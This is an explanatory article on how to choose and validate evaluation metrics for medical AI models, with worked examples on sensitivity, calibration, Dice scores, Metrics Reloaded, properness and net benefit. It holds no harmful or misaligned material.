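# Choosing and validating evaluation metrics for medical and scientific AI with domain experts and regulators

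## What evaluation metrics are and who has a stake in choosing them

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns an AI model's outputs, usually compared with a reference, into a number used to judge the model. The model might estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, or predict whether a new compound will damage the liver. Its score then informs decisions such as whether a hospital buys the software or a regulator allows it onto the market. A badly chosen metric can lead a regulator to approve a harmful model or reject a useful one, even if the score is calculated correctly.

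Researchers often choose metrics out of habit. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes researchers who routinely report popular measures instead of choosing measures that suit the problem.

Most metrics compare a model's outputs with a reference standard, which is the best available answer for each case, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's reading. That answer can sometimes be disputed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, notes in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that opinion and practice in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community determine which method counts as best. Where no standard exists, an expert panel may be able to create one. Any mistakes in the reference standard affect the score, so a model that agrees perfectly with a mistaken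 panel gets a perfect score.

### The basic measures

The simplest models answer yes or no. Comparing those answers with the reference standard sorts everyone tested into four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. True positives are people with the condition whom the model flags, and false negatives are people with the condition whom it misses. False positives, or false alarms, are people without the condition whom the model flags. True negatives are people without it whom the model clears. Four common metrics are ratios of these counts:

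- **Sensitivity** (or recall): of the people with the condition, the share whom the model flags.
- **Specificity**: of the people without the condition, the share whom the model clears.
- **Positive predictive value** (or precision): of the people whom the model flags, the share who have the condition.
- **Accuracy**: of everyone tested, the share whom the model classifies correctly.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the proportion of people known to have a condition who test positive. A patient with a positive result does not yet know whether she has the condition, so she needs the positive predictive value, which is the proportion of people with positive results who have it.

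Many medical models give a probability instead of a yes or no. Somebody then has to set a decision threshold, the predicted probability at or above which a doctor acts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as a case study. This model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The test data covered 894 women, 434 of them with a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignancy and 164 did not. Among the 316 it did not flag, 20 had a malignancy. Its sensitivity was therefore 95%, its specificity 64%, its positive predictive value 72% and its accuracy 79%, and all four would have been different at another threshold.

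Two further properties can be measured from the probabilities themselves, without a threshold. One is discrimination, which is how well a model gives higher probabilities to people who have the condition than to people who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

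Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 women a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 of them should have it. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with 23% more malignant tumours in the data than its probabilities implied. A model can have a high AUROC but poor calibration, or the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even the women at highest risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

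### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a hospital tests two cancer-detection models on the same 1,000 people, 50 of whom have cancer. (The figures are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 45 | 30 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 55 | 40 |
| Healthy people cleared | 895 | 910 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 94.2% | 95.8% |
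| Positive predictive value | 45% | 43% |

Each model makes 60 mistakes. Choosing A over B means finding 15 more cancers and raising 15 more false alarms. If a false alarm leads only to a second scan, most people would probably choose A. A looks less attractive if a false alarm leads to major surgery and the extra cancers are mostly slow-growing ones that would never have caused symptoms. Readers can't tell from the table which of these situations the hospital is in.

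Choosing between sensitivity and specificity requires the same judgement, because A has higher sensitivity and B has higher specificity. Accuracy also involves a judgement, since it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about melanoma, where a missed case can leave a patient untreated and a false alarm may bring anxiety and an unnecessary examination. The paper starts with an app advertised as detecting melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Likewise, in the invented example, a program that tells all 1,000 people they are healthy is right 950 times, so its accuracy is 95%, higher than that of either model.

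### What each party knows

**Clinicians and scientists** know the consequences of an error. In the example, they would know what the follow-up test involves and how fast the cancer grows. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses models that detect plasma cells, where low sensitivity can mean a missed diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer. High sensitivity takes priority in screening, but a doctor confirming a suspicion may want a different balance. In toxicology, scientists know the consequences of dropping a useful compound compared with carrying a toxic one forward.

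Van Calster and colleagues want medical rather than statistical arguments to set the decision threshold, but experts can still disagree about what it should be. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unneeded advanced operations for each malignancy treated with one, while a surgeon using a 40% threshold accepts up to 3 for every 2 malignancies.

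**Statisticians** know how a metric's value changes with circumstances. If A and B are used in a population where cancer is ten times rarer, with 50 cases among 10,000 people, and their sensitivity and specificity stay the same, A still finds 45 cancers and B still finds 30, but A now raises about 576 false alarms and B about 419. A's positive predictive value drops from 45% to 7%, and each extra cancer it finds comes with about ten extra false alarms instead of one. The two models' accuracy, previously tied, is now 94.2% for A and 95.6% for B, although neither model has changed. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which positive predictive value falls from 0.889 to 0.008 as the share of people with the condition falls from one in two to one in a thousand.

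A statistician would also ask how precise the estimates are. In a worked example from the FDA guidance, a test catches 44 of 51 cases, which gives a sensitivity of 86.3% with a 95% confidence interval of 74.3% to 93.2%. Model A's 90% is based on 50 cancers, so it is about as imprecise.

**Regulators** know what claim a metric has to support. A device comes with a statement of who should use it, on whom and for what, and the evidence has to match that statement. The FDA guidance even covers which terms developers should use for their results. A developer who tests a device on healthy volunteers outside the intended population should report those results separately and not call them "specificity". A developer who compares a device with something weaker than a reference standard may report agreement but not sensitivity.

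The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", where "accuracy" broadly means how well a system performs its task. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the Act prescribes no particular metric but requires providers to list and justify the ones they used.

**Patients** know which harms they would accept, and there is decent evidence that clinicians cannot simply answer for them. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) asked 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between a standard CT scan for bowel cancer and an enhanced one. The enhanced scan found one more cancer per 5,000 people screened, but with a number of extra false alarms that increased from one choice to the next. Each false alarm meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, with a stated 1-in-500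 risk of perforating the bowel. The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false alarms to find the additional cancer, compared with 1,250 for the median professional.

That second figure was the highest on offer, and 27 of the 72 patients would not trade away the extra detection at any level, so it is better read as "at least 4,250". People also may not have fully understood what they were accepting. At the stated risk, 4,250 colonoscopies would mean eight or nine perforations, and about a third of the people who had accepted the maximum changed their minds after seeing extra slides about the harms. Still, the gap between patients and professionals is large, and it fits with a colorectal screening study described in *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening*. In that study, doctors' guesses about their patients' preferences did not match what the patients reported.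 When doctors guessed wrong, they tended to assume that people who wanted screening would rather go without it.

Model A is the better choice in both populations by the standards of either group in the bowel cancer study, but the two models have equal accuracy in one population and B has higher accuracy in the other. This is a reason to distrust accuracy for that kind of screening, but it may not apply to a cancer with a more dangerous follow-up.

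Patients also don't share a single view. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment with 1,018 people in the UK. The number of deaths prevented influenced their choices most. False positives and false negatives came next, with about equal influence, but the survey offered up to 500 false positives per 1,000 people and at most 50 false negatives, so each false negative weighed roughly ten times as much as each false positive. That ratio is far below the thousands in the bowel cancer study, perhaps partly because this survey asked about deaths separately. Only about a quarter of participants traded benefits against harms. About two-thirds chiefly wanted screening, and the researchers estimated that this group would probably take it up even if it brought only harms. Averaging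 these groups' answers to set a metric's single weight for false alarms would hide most of what they said.

People can combine these kinds of knowledge only if everyone understands the metric under discussion. Participants in an interdisciplinary workshop, reported in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), wanted metrics that different stakeholder groups can understand. The AUROC may not meet this need, because even clinicians do not always understand it, according to *A framework for validating AI in precision medicine* (Tsopra, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021). Counts of people are probably a safer starting point, since a patient can weigh 15 cancers against 15 false alarms.

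### Validating a model and validating a metric

The word "validation" causes confusion because some AI developers use it to mean tuning, the stage at which they compare a few candidate models before the final test. The FDA generally avoids that usage because the word has a specific regulatory definition, according to its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the joint Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health, defines validating a tool as establishing that its performance is "acceptable for its intended purpose".

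Models and metrics are both tools in this sense, but they have different purposes. Validating a model means showing that it performs well enough for its use, as measured by some metric. Validating a metric means gathering evidence that a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Testing model A on another 10,000 people would give a more precise estimate of its accuracy, but it would not help anyone decide whether accuracy is a sensible basis for choosing between A and B. Three kinds of evidence can support a metric: its mathematical behaviour, its agreement with experts, and its link to patient outcomes.

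A metric's mathematical behaviour is the easiest to study because it requires no patients. Baygin and colleagues built three sets of predictions with an identical AUROC of 0.825 but very different calibration. The probabilities were not extreme enough in the first set, about right in the second, and far too extreme in the third. A high AUROC therefore cannot by itself support a claim that doctors can trust the probabilities as stated. Van Calster and colleagues also ask whether a measure is proper, meaning that its expected value is best when the model reports the correct probabilities. Constructed cases can prove that a metric can mislead but, as Baygin and colleagues acknowledge, not how often it does so in published work.

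Agreement with experts matters most where no formula measures quality, as with a written clinical note. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a clinician picks the best and worst of several AI-written notes about the same patient, then writes a scoring rubric. The rubric passes only if, over repeated scoring, the best note's lowest score is above the worst note's highest. This tests the rubric, not the program that wrote the notes. The test is fairly easy, because a rubric that separates the best note from the worst may still fail to distinguish between two middling ones.

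*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) applies similar thinking to automated judges, language models that score the outputs of other models. It recommends measuring how well the judge's scores agree with physicians' scores, then comparing that with how well physicians agree with one another. It also warns that validating a judge on someone else's task does not validate it for your own. This kind of evidence helps assess construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is said to measure. But the evidence can only be as good as the experts' judgement, and the bowel cancer study shows that experts and patients can want different things.

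Evidence linking a metric to patient outcomes is the hardest to get. Tsopra and colleagues distinguish an algorithm's performance on existing data from its effect on patients, which they would ideally measure in a randomised trial. They caution that metrics such as the AUROC do not necessarily reflect clinical efficacy. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) looked at medical benchmarks for language models and found a significant gap in the evidence that benchmark scores have practical relevance.

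Data on patient outcomes are also scarce. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, 22 of which had been validated in a randomised trial. Even a successful trial mainly shows that one model helped. To treat a metric as a surrogate, or stand-in, for patient outcomes, researchers would need to know that better scores go with better outcomes. That requires outcome data on several models, or several versions of one model, with different scores.

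## Matching the metric to the model's intended use

A model's context of use is the question it helps answer, its role in answering that question, and the people and setting involved. For medical devices, the closest regulatory term is "intended use". Two hospitals can run the same software in different contexts, so a metric that suits one may be misleading at the other.

### One scan reader, three uses

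Suppose a hospital tests software that reads chest CT scans on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a lung tumour. For each scan, the software gives a probability of a tumour and outlines anything suspicious. Ninety of the tumours are easy to see, and the software gives them higher probabilities than any healthy scan. The other ten are so faint that the software cannot distinguish them from healthy lungs, and their probabilities are scattered among those of the healthy scans.

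The hospital could use the software to sort its queue so that a radiologist reads the most suspicious scans first. The first 90 scans would all show tumours, and the radiologist would still read the rest. The AUROC of about 0.95 is a fair summary here because the job is to rank scans.

The hospital might instead want to rule out disease, with no radiologist looking at the scans that the software clears. If the doctors insist on catching 99% of tumours, the threshold has to be low enough to flag nine of the ten faint ones, which would also flag about 90% of the healthy scans. The software would spare the radiologist only about 90 scans in 1,000. The AUROC is still 0.95, but the useful number is now the specificity at 99% sensitivity, which is about 10%. When a task requires a particular value of one measure, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, suggest fixing that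 measure at the required value and reporting another. They add that developers should set the threshold on data separate from those used to produce the final score.

A third use is to measure a known tumour before and after treatment. Sensitivity and specificity don't help here, because the doctor already knows the tumour is there and needs to know how far the measured volume is from the true one.

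Other uses of an outline need other metrics. Radiotherapy planners need exact edges, because the treatment has to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue around it. A biologist tracking moving cells under a microscope may care more about each cell's centre. Maier-Hein and colleagues point out that the two jobs should have different metrics even though the same type of neural network could do both.

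Clinicians tend to want simpler measures than engineers do. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) gives the example of liver outlines, where a clinician may care about the liver's volume but not about how many boundary pixels are correct. However, an outline of the right size in the wrong place would get a perfect score for volume.

### Three kinds of mistake

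*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports 97 different metrics from about 15 years of biomedical image analysis competitions. It also examines 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022, and reports that the organisers of 24% of them gave common practice as the reason for their choice of metrics. More than half gave no reason, according to the 2025 article.

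Metric names add to the confusion. A well-known 2018 competition on outlining cells introduced a "mean average precision" whose formula does not use precision in the usual sense, and influential later papers adopted the name. Three other competitions based their final rankings on two metrics that had different names but were identical.

Maier-Hein and colleagues sort mistakes in the use of metrics into three kinds: choosing the wrong problem category, choosing a poor metric for the right category, and applying a suitable metric badly.

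Choosing the wrong category often means treating a detection task as an outlining task. Suppose a brain scan shows one large lesion of 950 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and five small ones of 10 voxels each. A model that outlines the large lesion perfectly and misses the rest has a sensitivity per voxel of 95%, because it found 950 of the 1,000 diseased voxels. But its sensitivity per lesion is only 17%, because it found one lesion of six. If the small lesions matter clinically, the 95% figure is dangerously misleading.

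Poor selection can happen even when the category is right. The most common metric for outlines is the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of pixels inside both outlines, FP the number only in the model's, and FN the number only in the reference. A perfect match scores 1. If the model misses one pixel of a 4-pixel structure, the score is 6/7, or 0.857. If it misses one pixel of a 400-pixel structure, the score is 798/799, or 0.999. Two experts drawing the outline by hand could easily differ by a pixel, so for very small structures, a low Dice score may reflect an imprecise reference as much as a bad model.

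Poor application often comes from averaging. Suppose a team tests two models on 900 images from one hospital and 100 from another, with these invented Dice scores:

| | Hospital 1 (900 images) | Hospital 2 (100 images) | Average over images | Average over hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.870 | 0.750 |
| Model D | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.845 | 0.825 |

Model C does better if the team averages over images, but model D does better if it averages over hospitals. The average over images estimates how well a model would do on more images from the same mix, nine-tenths of which come from hospital 1. A third hospital thinking of buying the software needs to know how well it would work at a new hospital, and for that purpose the 1,000 images provide only two observations, one from each hospital. Neither average would be a precise guide, but C's poor result at hospital 2 should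 worry the buyer, and it has little effect on the average over images.

Missing results can distort an average too. If a model returns nothing for a difficult image and the team leaves that image out, the average goes up. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend giving such images the worst possible score.

### From a description of the task to a set of metrics

The Metrics Reloaded framework, published in *Nature Methods* in 2024, is meant to prevent all three kinds of mistake. A consortium of 73 experts agreed on it through a Delphi process, in which a panel answers repeated surveys and sees the group's answers between rounds. An online tool takes users through the steps.

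The user begins by assigning the task to one of four problem categories:

- **Image-level classification** gives a label to a whole image, such as "cancer".
- **Object detection** finds and labels an unknown number of structures, such as lesions in a brain scan.
- **Semantic segmentation** gives a label to every pixel, such as "liver" or "not liver".
- **Instance segmentation** outlines each structure separately, so that two touching cells count as two.

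The task category rules out some metrics. In object detection, true negatives can't be counted, because there is no definite number of places where a lesion could have been but wasn't. Accuracy, specificity and the AUROC all require that count, so object detection can't use them.

Next, the user fills in a problem fingerprint, a structured list of the properties of the task that bear on which metrics suit it. Most items have a yes-or-no answer or a few options. Besides the problem category, they fall into four groups:

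| Group | Example question | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Domain interest | Do exact boundaries matter? | If so, add a metric that compares boundaries |
| Target structure | Are the structures tubular, like blood vessels? | If so, consider a version of Dice based on centre lines |
| Data set | Is the condition as common in the test data as in the target population? | If not, avoid accuracy |
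| Algorithm output | Does the model give scores or only labels? | Without scores, calibration cannot be assessed |

Answering these questions takes knowledge of the field, but Maier-Hein and colleagues argue that the answers affect metric choice in largely the same way in every field. The recommendations are almost identical for outlining an embryo in a microscope image and a liver in a CT scan, because both are single large objects.

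The answers then determine the path through a decision tree. For image-level classification, this can lead to up to four types of metric: one covering all classes together, one for each class at a chosen threshold, one covering all thresholds (such as the AUROC), and one for calibration. For segmentation, the usual result is an overlap metric plus a boundary metric, because overlap metrics are insensitive to shape and boundary metrics can miss holes inside a structure. For detection, the user also has to define first what counts as finding an object and what happens when two predictions match the same one.

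When two metrics are both defensible, a written guide explains the trade-off and the user chooses. Users can also add metrics for their own application, or for properties such as speed and energy use.

The model's design should not influence the choice of metric. Many developers train networks to maximise a version of the Dice score, but Maier-Hein and colleagues do not accept that as a reason to judge the finished model by Dice.

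The last step is to apply the metrics to the data, which involves decisions about averaging, missing results, confidence intervals and reporting.

### A mammogram classifier from start to finish

One of the consortium's worked examples is a model that classifies mammograms by whether they show breast cancer. This is image-level classification because the model assigns one label to the whole image. If radiologists also needed to know where the tumour was, the task would be object detection and the rest of the path would change.

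A team filling in the fingerprint for a screening programme would probably record that a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, that cancers are rare in the data, and that the model gives probabilities. It might also record that doctors will act when the predicted risk is above some level, and that the aim is to compare several models.

For this case, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend only metrics for the class of interest, not metrics that cover all classes together. At a chosen threshold, they recommend net benefit, which is the share of cases that are true positives minus the share that are false positives, with the second share multiplied by the odds of the threshold. Net benefit suits tasks where the threshold is set by weighing benefits against harms. For instance, if doctors act on any risk above 10%, nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

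They recommend average precision instead of the AUROC for measuring performance across all thresholds. Average precision summarises how positive predictive value changes as sensitivity rises. When cancers are rare, the AUROC depends heavily on the many healthy women and can look excellent even when most of the women flagged are healthy.

For calibration, the consortium recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer). Lower scores are better, and the score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. But in its summary sheet for the Brier score, the consortium advises care when one class is much rarer than the other. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a useless model that gives everyone a probability of zero gets a Brier score of 0.005, which looks nearly perfect. The team would have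 to compare each model's score with that of such a naive model, and the sheet lists a variant that does this. So even a user who follows the path correctly needs to read the notes on each metric.

The team then applies the three metrics. If some women have more images than others, the team should not treat all the images as independent cases. It should report confidence intervals and the full confusion matrix, and check the results separately for each hospital, scanner and patient group. Maier-Hein and colleagues also advise against reporting many decimal places, since experts' disagreement about the reference is usually larger than the differences those decimals show.

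### When the images are video

The consortium designed its framework for images, and surgical video raises further problems. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with a panel of 92 experts, most of them technical and about a third clinical, to list these problems in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*. The project began in 2023 with a survey and a workshop. The core team then searched the literature, used AI research tools to check for omissions, and refined the list over six rounds of surveys. In the round that settled the list, agreement was 98%, though only 53% of the panel took part.

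The list has 18 pitfalls: six about data, seven about choosing and setting up metrics, and five about averaging and reporting. To see how common they were, pairs of reviewers read 46 papers on surgical AI from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical imaging. Only 30% of the papers properly justified their choice of metric, and another 20% justified it only by the metric's popularity. In 66%, the reviewers could not tell how the results had been averaged. One paper reported confidence intervals. In a simpler check, a single reviewer read 89 papers from the 2025 conference and found no systematic improvement.

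The most obvious gap was in evaluating performance over time. In 77% of the 2023 papers, researchers assessed nothing specific to data that unfold over time, and only one paper used a metric for consistency over time. A model that recognises the phase of an operation may flicker between right and wrong answers from one frame to the next and still have higher accuracy than a steadier model that would be easier to work with. Tolerances can also hide timing errors. If a predicted event time counts as correct within five seconds, a miss of six seconds counts the same as a miss of ten minutes.

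Latency is the delay before the model produces its output. A warning about a blood vessel is useless if it arrives after the surgeon has cut, however accurate it is. Reinke and colleagues say that existing measures rarely capture whether a system's latency stays within safe limits, and that many clinically relevant properties may have no established metric. A decision tree can't help much in these cases because it may not include the right metric.

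The reference is often uncertain too. Experts disagree about exactly when one phase of an operation ends and the next begins, or where an instrument's edge lies, so a model's score can depend on which expert's answers serve as the reference. In 98% of the 2023 papers, the researchers did not report how much their experts disagreed.

The study also includes experiments on existing data that suggest how much these choices matter. Frames from the same operation resemble each other, so thousands of frames from ten operations carry much less information than thousands of independent images. When Reinke and colleagues took this into account, the confidence intervals became about 2.3 times as wide for Dice scores and 13.3 times as wide for mean average precision in recognising surgical actions.

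Researchers ranked ten algorithms from a competition on outlining surgical instruments, first by the competition's own method and then with five other ways of combining the same scores. Four of the five alternatives produced a different winner. One of the alternatives used weights from clinicians for the importance and complexity of each phase of the operation, which is a practical way for domain experts to influence a metric without designing one.

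An overall score could also hide a specific weakness. The typical Dice score fell by 0.34 in frames where instruments crossed each other, which a surgeon would presumably want to know before relying on the software.

### A second decision tool

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US initiative that shares medical images for research, offers a similar tool. *MIDRC-MetricTree* (Drukker, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive decision tree with links to software, references and short tutorial videos. The team, which included FDA staff, built the tree from a literature review and discussions with a statistician and an expert in regulatory science, rather than through a large consensus process.

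MetricTree covers five types of task. It shares classification, detection and segmentation with Metrics Reloaded. The other two are estimation and time-to-event analysis, such as predicting how long until a patient goes into hospital. The lung software's third use, measuring a tumour, might fit under estimation. In Metrics Reloaded, the user would treat it as segmentation and add a metric for volume.

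MetricTree also puts more emphasis on the reference standard. For a yes-or-no classification, the user states whether the reference is reliable, meaning that it would come out the same if someone repeated the process, and whether the model gives a label or a score. A laboratory test for COVID-19 would usually count as reliable, while a radiologist's visual judgement of severity would not. For outlines, the user also states how many people drew the reference. Drukker and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed way to handle large differences between people's outlines. Researchers usually merge the outlines into one, which may not account for the disagreement.

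Those two questions are quick to answer, but they cover little of the context of use. A hospital that wants to sort its queue and one that wants to rule out disease could give identical answers and get the same list of methods. The Metrics Reloaded fingerprint would distinguish the two hospitals because it has an item on how the user will turn scores into decisions. A team could reasonably use both tools, with MetricTree as a check on the reference standard and Metrics Reloaded for the details of the task.

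### What the tools leave undecided

Metrics Reloaded covers only image tasks in which the right answer is a category. A toxicologist predicting the dose at which a compound damages the liver, or a hospital judging AI-written clinical notes, would need other guidance. The developers are extending the framework to image reconstruction, image synthesis and surgery.

Both tools also depend on an honest and well-informed description of the task. Drukker and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a reference is reliable enough is somewhat subjective. Maier-Hein and colleagues advise users who are unsure about an item to follow every branch that might apply. This is sensible because the doubt doesn't matter if the branches lead to the same metrics, but it doesn't help when a developer skews the answers to get a flattering metric. Having a clinician from the intended setting fill in the fingerprint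 with the developer would offer some protection.

Some items in the fingerprint require information that nobody has agreed on. For example, the user has to supply figures for how serious each type of error is relative to the others, and in the bowel cancer study patients and professionals gave very different ones. Choosing a metric also doesn't settle how high the score must be, which Drukker and colleagues note depends on the application and on whether the setting is research or clinical practice.

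Maier-Hein and colleagues limit their framework to technical validation, so a metric that fits the task description may still not predict patient outcomes.

It is also unclear how much the tools improve people's choices. Maier-Hein and colleagues did not compare users of their framework with non-users. They relied on expert agreement, public feedback and worked cases, explaining that no one has a list of known best metrics to test the framework against. Metric choices in the 2025 conference papers on surgical AI, published after the framework, were no better justified overall. This is weak evidence against the framework, since it was not designed for video and the researchers may never have used it.

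A direct test of a tool for choosing metrics would give the same tasks to teams with and without it. Marking their answers against the tool's own recommendations would almost certainly favor the teams that had used it. A fairer test might use tasks where researchers already know which of several models worked best in practice, and check which teams chose metrics that ranked that model first.

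## How a metric should handle probabilities and unequal errors

After settling its context of use, a team still has to ask whether a model could get a better score on each shortlisted metric by reporting the wrong probabilities, and how many false alarms the metric treats as equal to one missed case. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) builds its guidance around these two questions. It assesses 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a tumour is malignant.

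### Five domains and two tests

The measures fall into five domains:

| Domain | Question | Measures assessed | Measures that pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do people with the condition get higher probabilities than people without it? | 3 | 1 (AUROC) |
| Calibration | Do the probabilities match observed frequencies? | 6 | 6 |
| Overall performance | How close are the probabilities to what happened? | 9 | 7 (including the Brier score) |
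| Classification | At a given threshold, does the model sort people correctly? | 11 | 0 |
| Clinical utility | Do the resulting decisions do more good than harm? | 3 | 3 (including net benefit) |

One test of a performance measure is whether it is proper, meaning that wrong probabilities aren't expected to score better than correct ones. The other is whether it has a clear focus, meaning that it either describes the predictions statistically or evaluates the consequences of acting on them, using weights someone has chosen for each type of error. Of 32 measures, 17 pass both tests, 14 pass one, and only F1, a popular combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value, fails both.

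A measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected value, semi-proper if the correct probabilities achieve it but some wrong ones do too, and improper if wrong probabilities can do better than correct ones. The AUROC is semi-proper because it depends only on the order of the probabilities.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition. They prefer a calibration plot to a single number because a model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones, and the number doesn't show the direction of the error. They accept sensitivity and specificity as extra description if a study reports the two together.

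### Why the Brier score is proper

The Brier score averages the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of a malignant tumour and a model reports the probability q. Her squared error will be (1 − q)² if the tumour is malignant and q² if it is benign, so its expected value is:

0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q² = (q − 0.2)² + 0.16

The right-hand side is smallest when q is 0.2, the correct probability. More generally, if any patient's true chance is p, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest only when q = p, so the score is strictly proper.

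The score would no longer reward a model for reporting the true probability if it used the absolute difference instead of its square. For a woman whose chance of cancer is one in five, the expected error would be 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q, or 0.2 + 0.6q. This is lowest when q is zero, so the model would score best by reporting that she had no chance of cancer. Van Calster and colleagues advise against this measure, which is called the mean absolute prediction error.

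Accuracy has a similar flaw, because it can favor a model that reports the wrong risk. If surgeons have chosen a threshold of 10%, they want to operate on this woman, whose risk is 20%. A model that correctly reports 20% flags her, but that classification has only a 20% chance of being right, whereas a model that wrongly reports 5% doesn't flag her, and its classification has an 80% chance of being right.

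Van Calster and colleagues used 2,000 simulated data sets, in which they knew everyone's true probability, to show how large the effect can be. About 30% of people had the condition, and the threshold was 10%. The correct probabilities had an average accuracy of 41%. A distorted version that pushed every probability below 50% towards 0 and every other probability towards 1 had an accuracy of 74%. Accuracy avoids this problem only when the threshold is 50%, which doctors would rarely want.

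### What recalibration did to ADNEX

The ovarian tumour model ADNEX gave 894 women probabilities of malignancy that added up to about 353 expected cases, but 434 of the women had a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues corrected this underestimate with a logistic regression that adjusted all the probabilities without changing the women's order of predicted risk.

| Measure | Properness | Before | After |
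|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | Strictly proper | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUROC | Semi-proper | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Net benefit at 10% | Semi-proper | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at 10% | Improper | 79% | 69% |
| F1 at 10% | Improper | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Matthews coefficient at 10% | Improper | 0.63 | 0.48 |

After the correction, all the strictly proper measures improved, but six of the seven measures that summarise classification in one number got worse. A team that compared the two versions by accuracy would have rejected the correction.

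Recalibration raised the probabilities, so more women crossed the 10% threshold. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that the number flagged rose from 578 to 696. Of the 118 newly flagged women, 13 had a malignant tumour and 105 did not. In the accuracy calculation, these count as 13 mistakes corrected and 105 new ones made, so accuracy fell. But about 11% of these women had a malignancy, and a surgeon with a 10% threshold wants to operate on women at that level of risk.

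Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX and scored it again on the same women, which makes the new version look better than it is, though probably only slightly, because the correction has only two adjustable numbers. The gain in net benefit is also tiny, so the example is stronger evidence against using accuracy as a metric than it is that recalibration would have helped these patients much.

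### From harms to a weight

The threshold is where clinicians' values enter the calculation. Let B be the benefit of advanced surgery for a woman with a malignant tumour, compared with missing the malignancy. Let H be the harm of advanced surgery for a woman with a benign tumour, compared with sparing her the operation. If a woman's chance of malignancy is t, surgery has an expected benefit of tB and an expected harm of (1 − t)H. The threshold is the point where the two are equal:

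tB = (1 − t)H, so H/B = t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, H/B is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. A surgeon who chooses 10% is therefore treating one missed malignancy as nine times as bad as one unneeded operation. Net benefit uses this ratio as the weight for false positives (FP), while each true positive (TP) counts as 1 and n is the number of patients:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

ADNEX flagged 414 women with a malignancy and 164 without one, so its net benefit was:

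414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

That number means little until it is compared with what the surgeons could do without a model. Operating on everyone as if every tumour were malignant would give:

434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9 = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428

Giving nobody advanced surgery has a net benefit of zero, so ADNEX does better than operating on everyone or on no one. Its lead of 0.014 over operating on everyone is equivalent to finding about 14 more malignancies per 1,000 women with no extra unneeded surgery, or to avoiding about 130 unneeded operations per 1,000 women with no extra missed malignancy.

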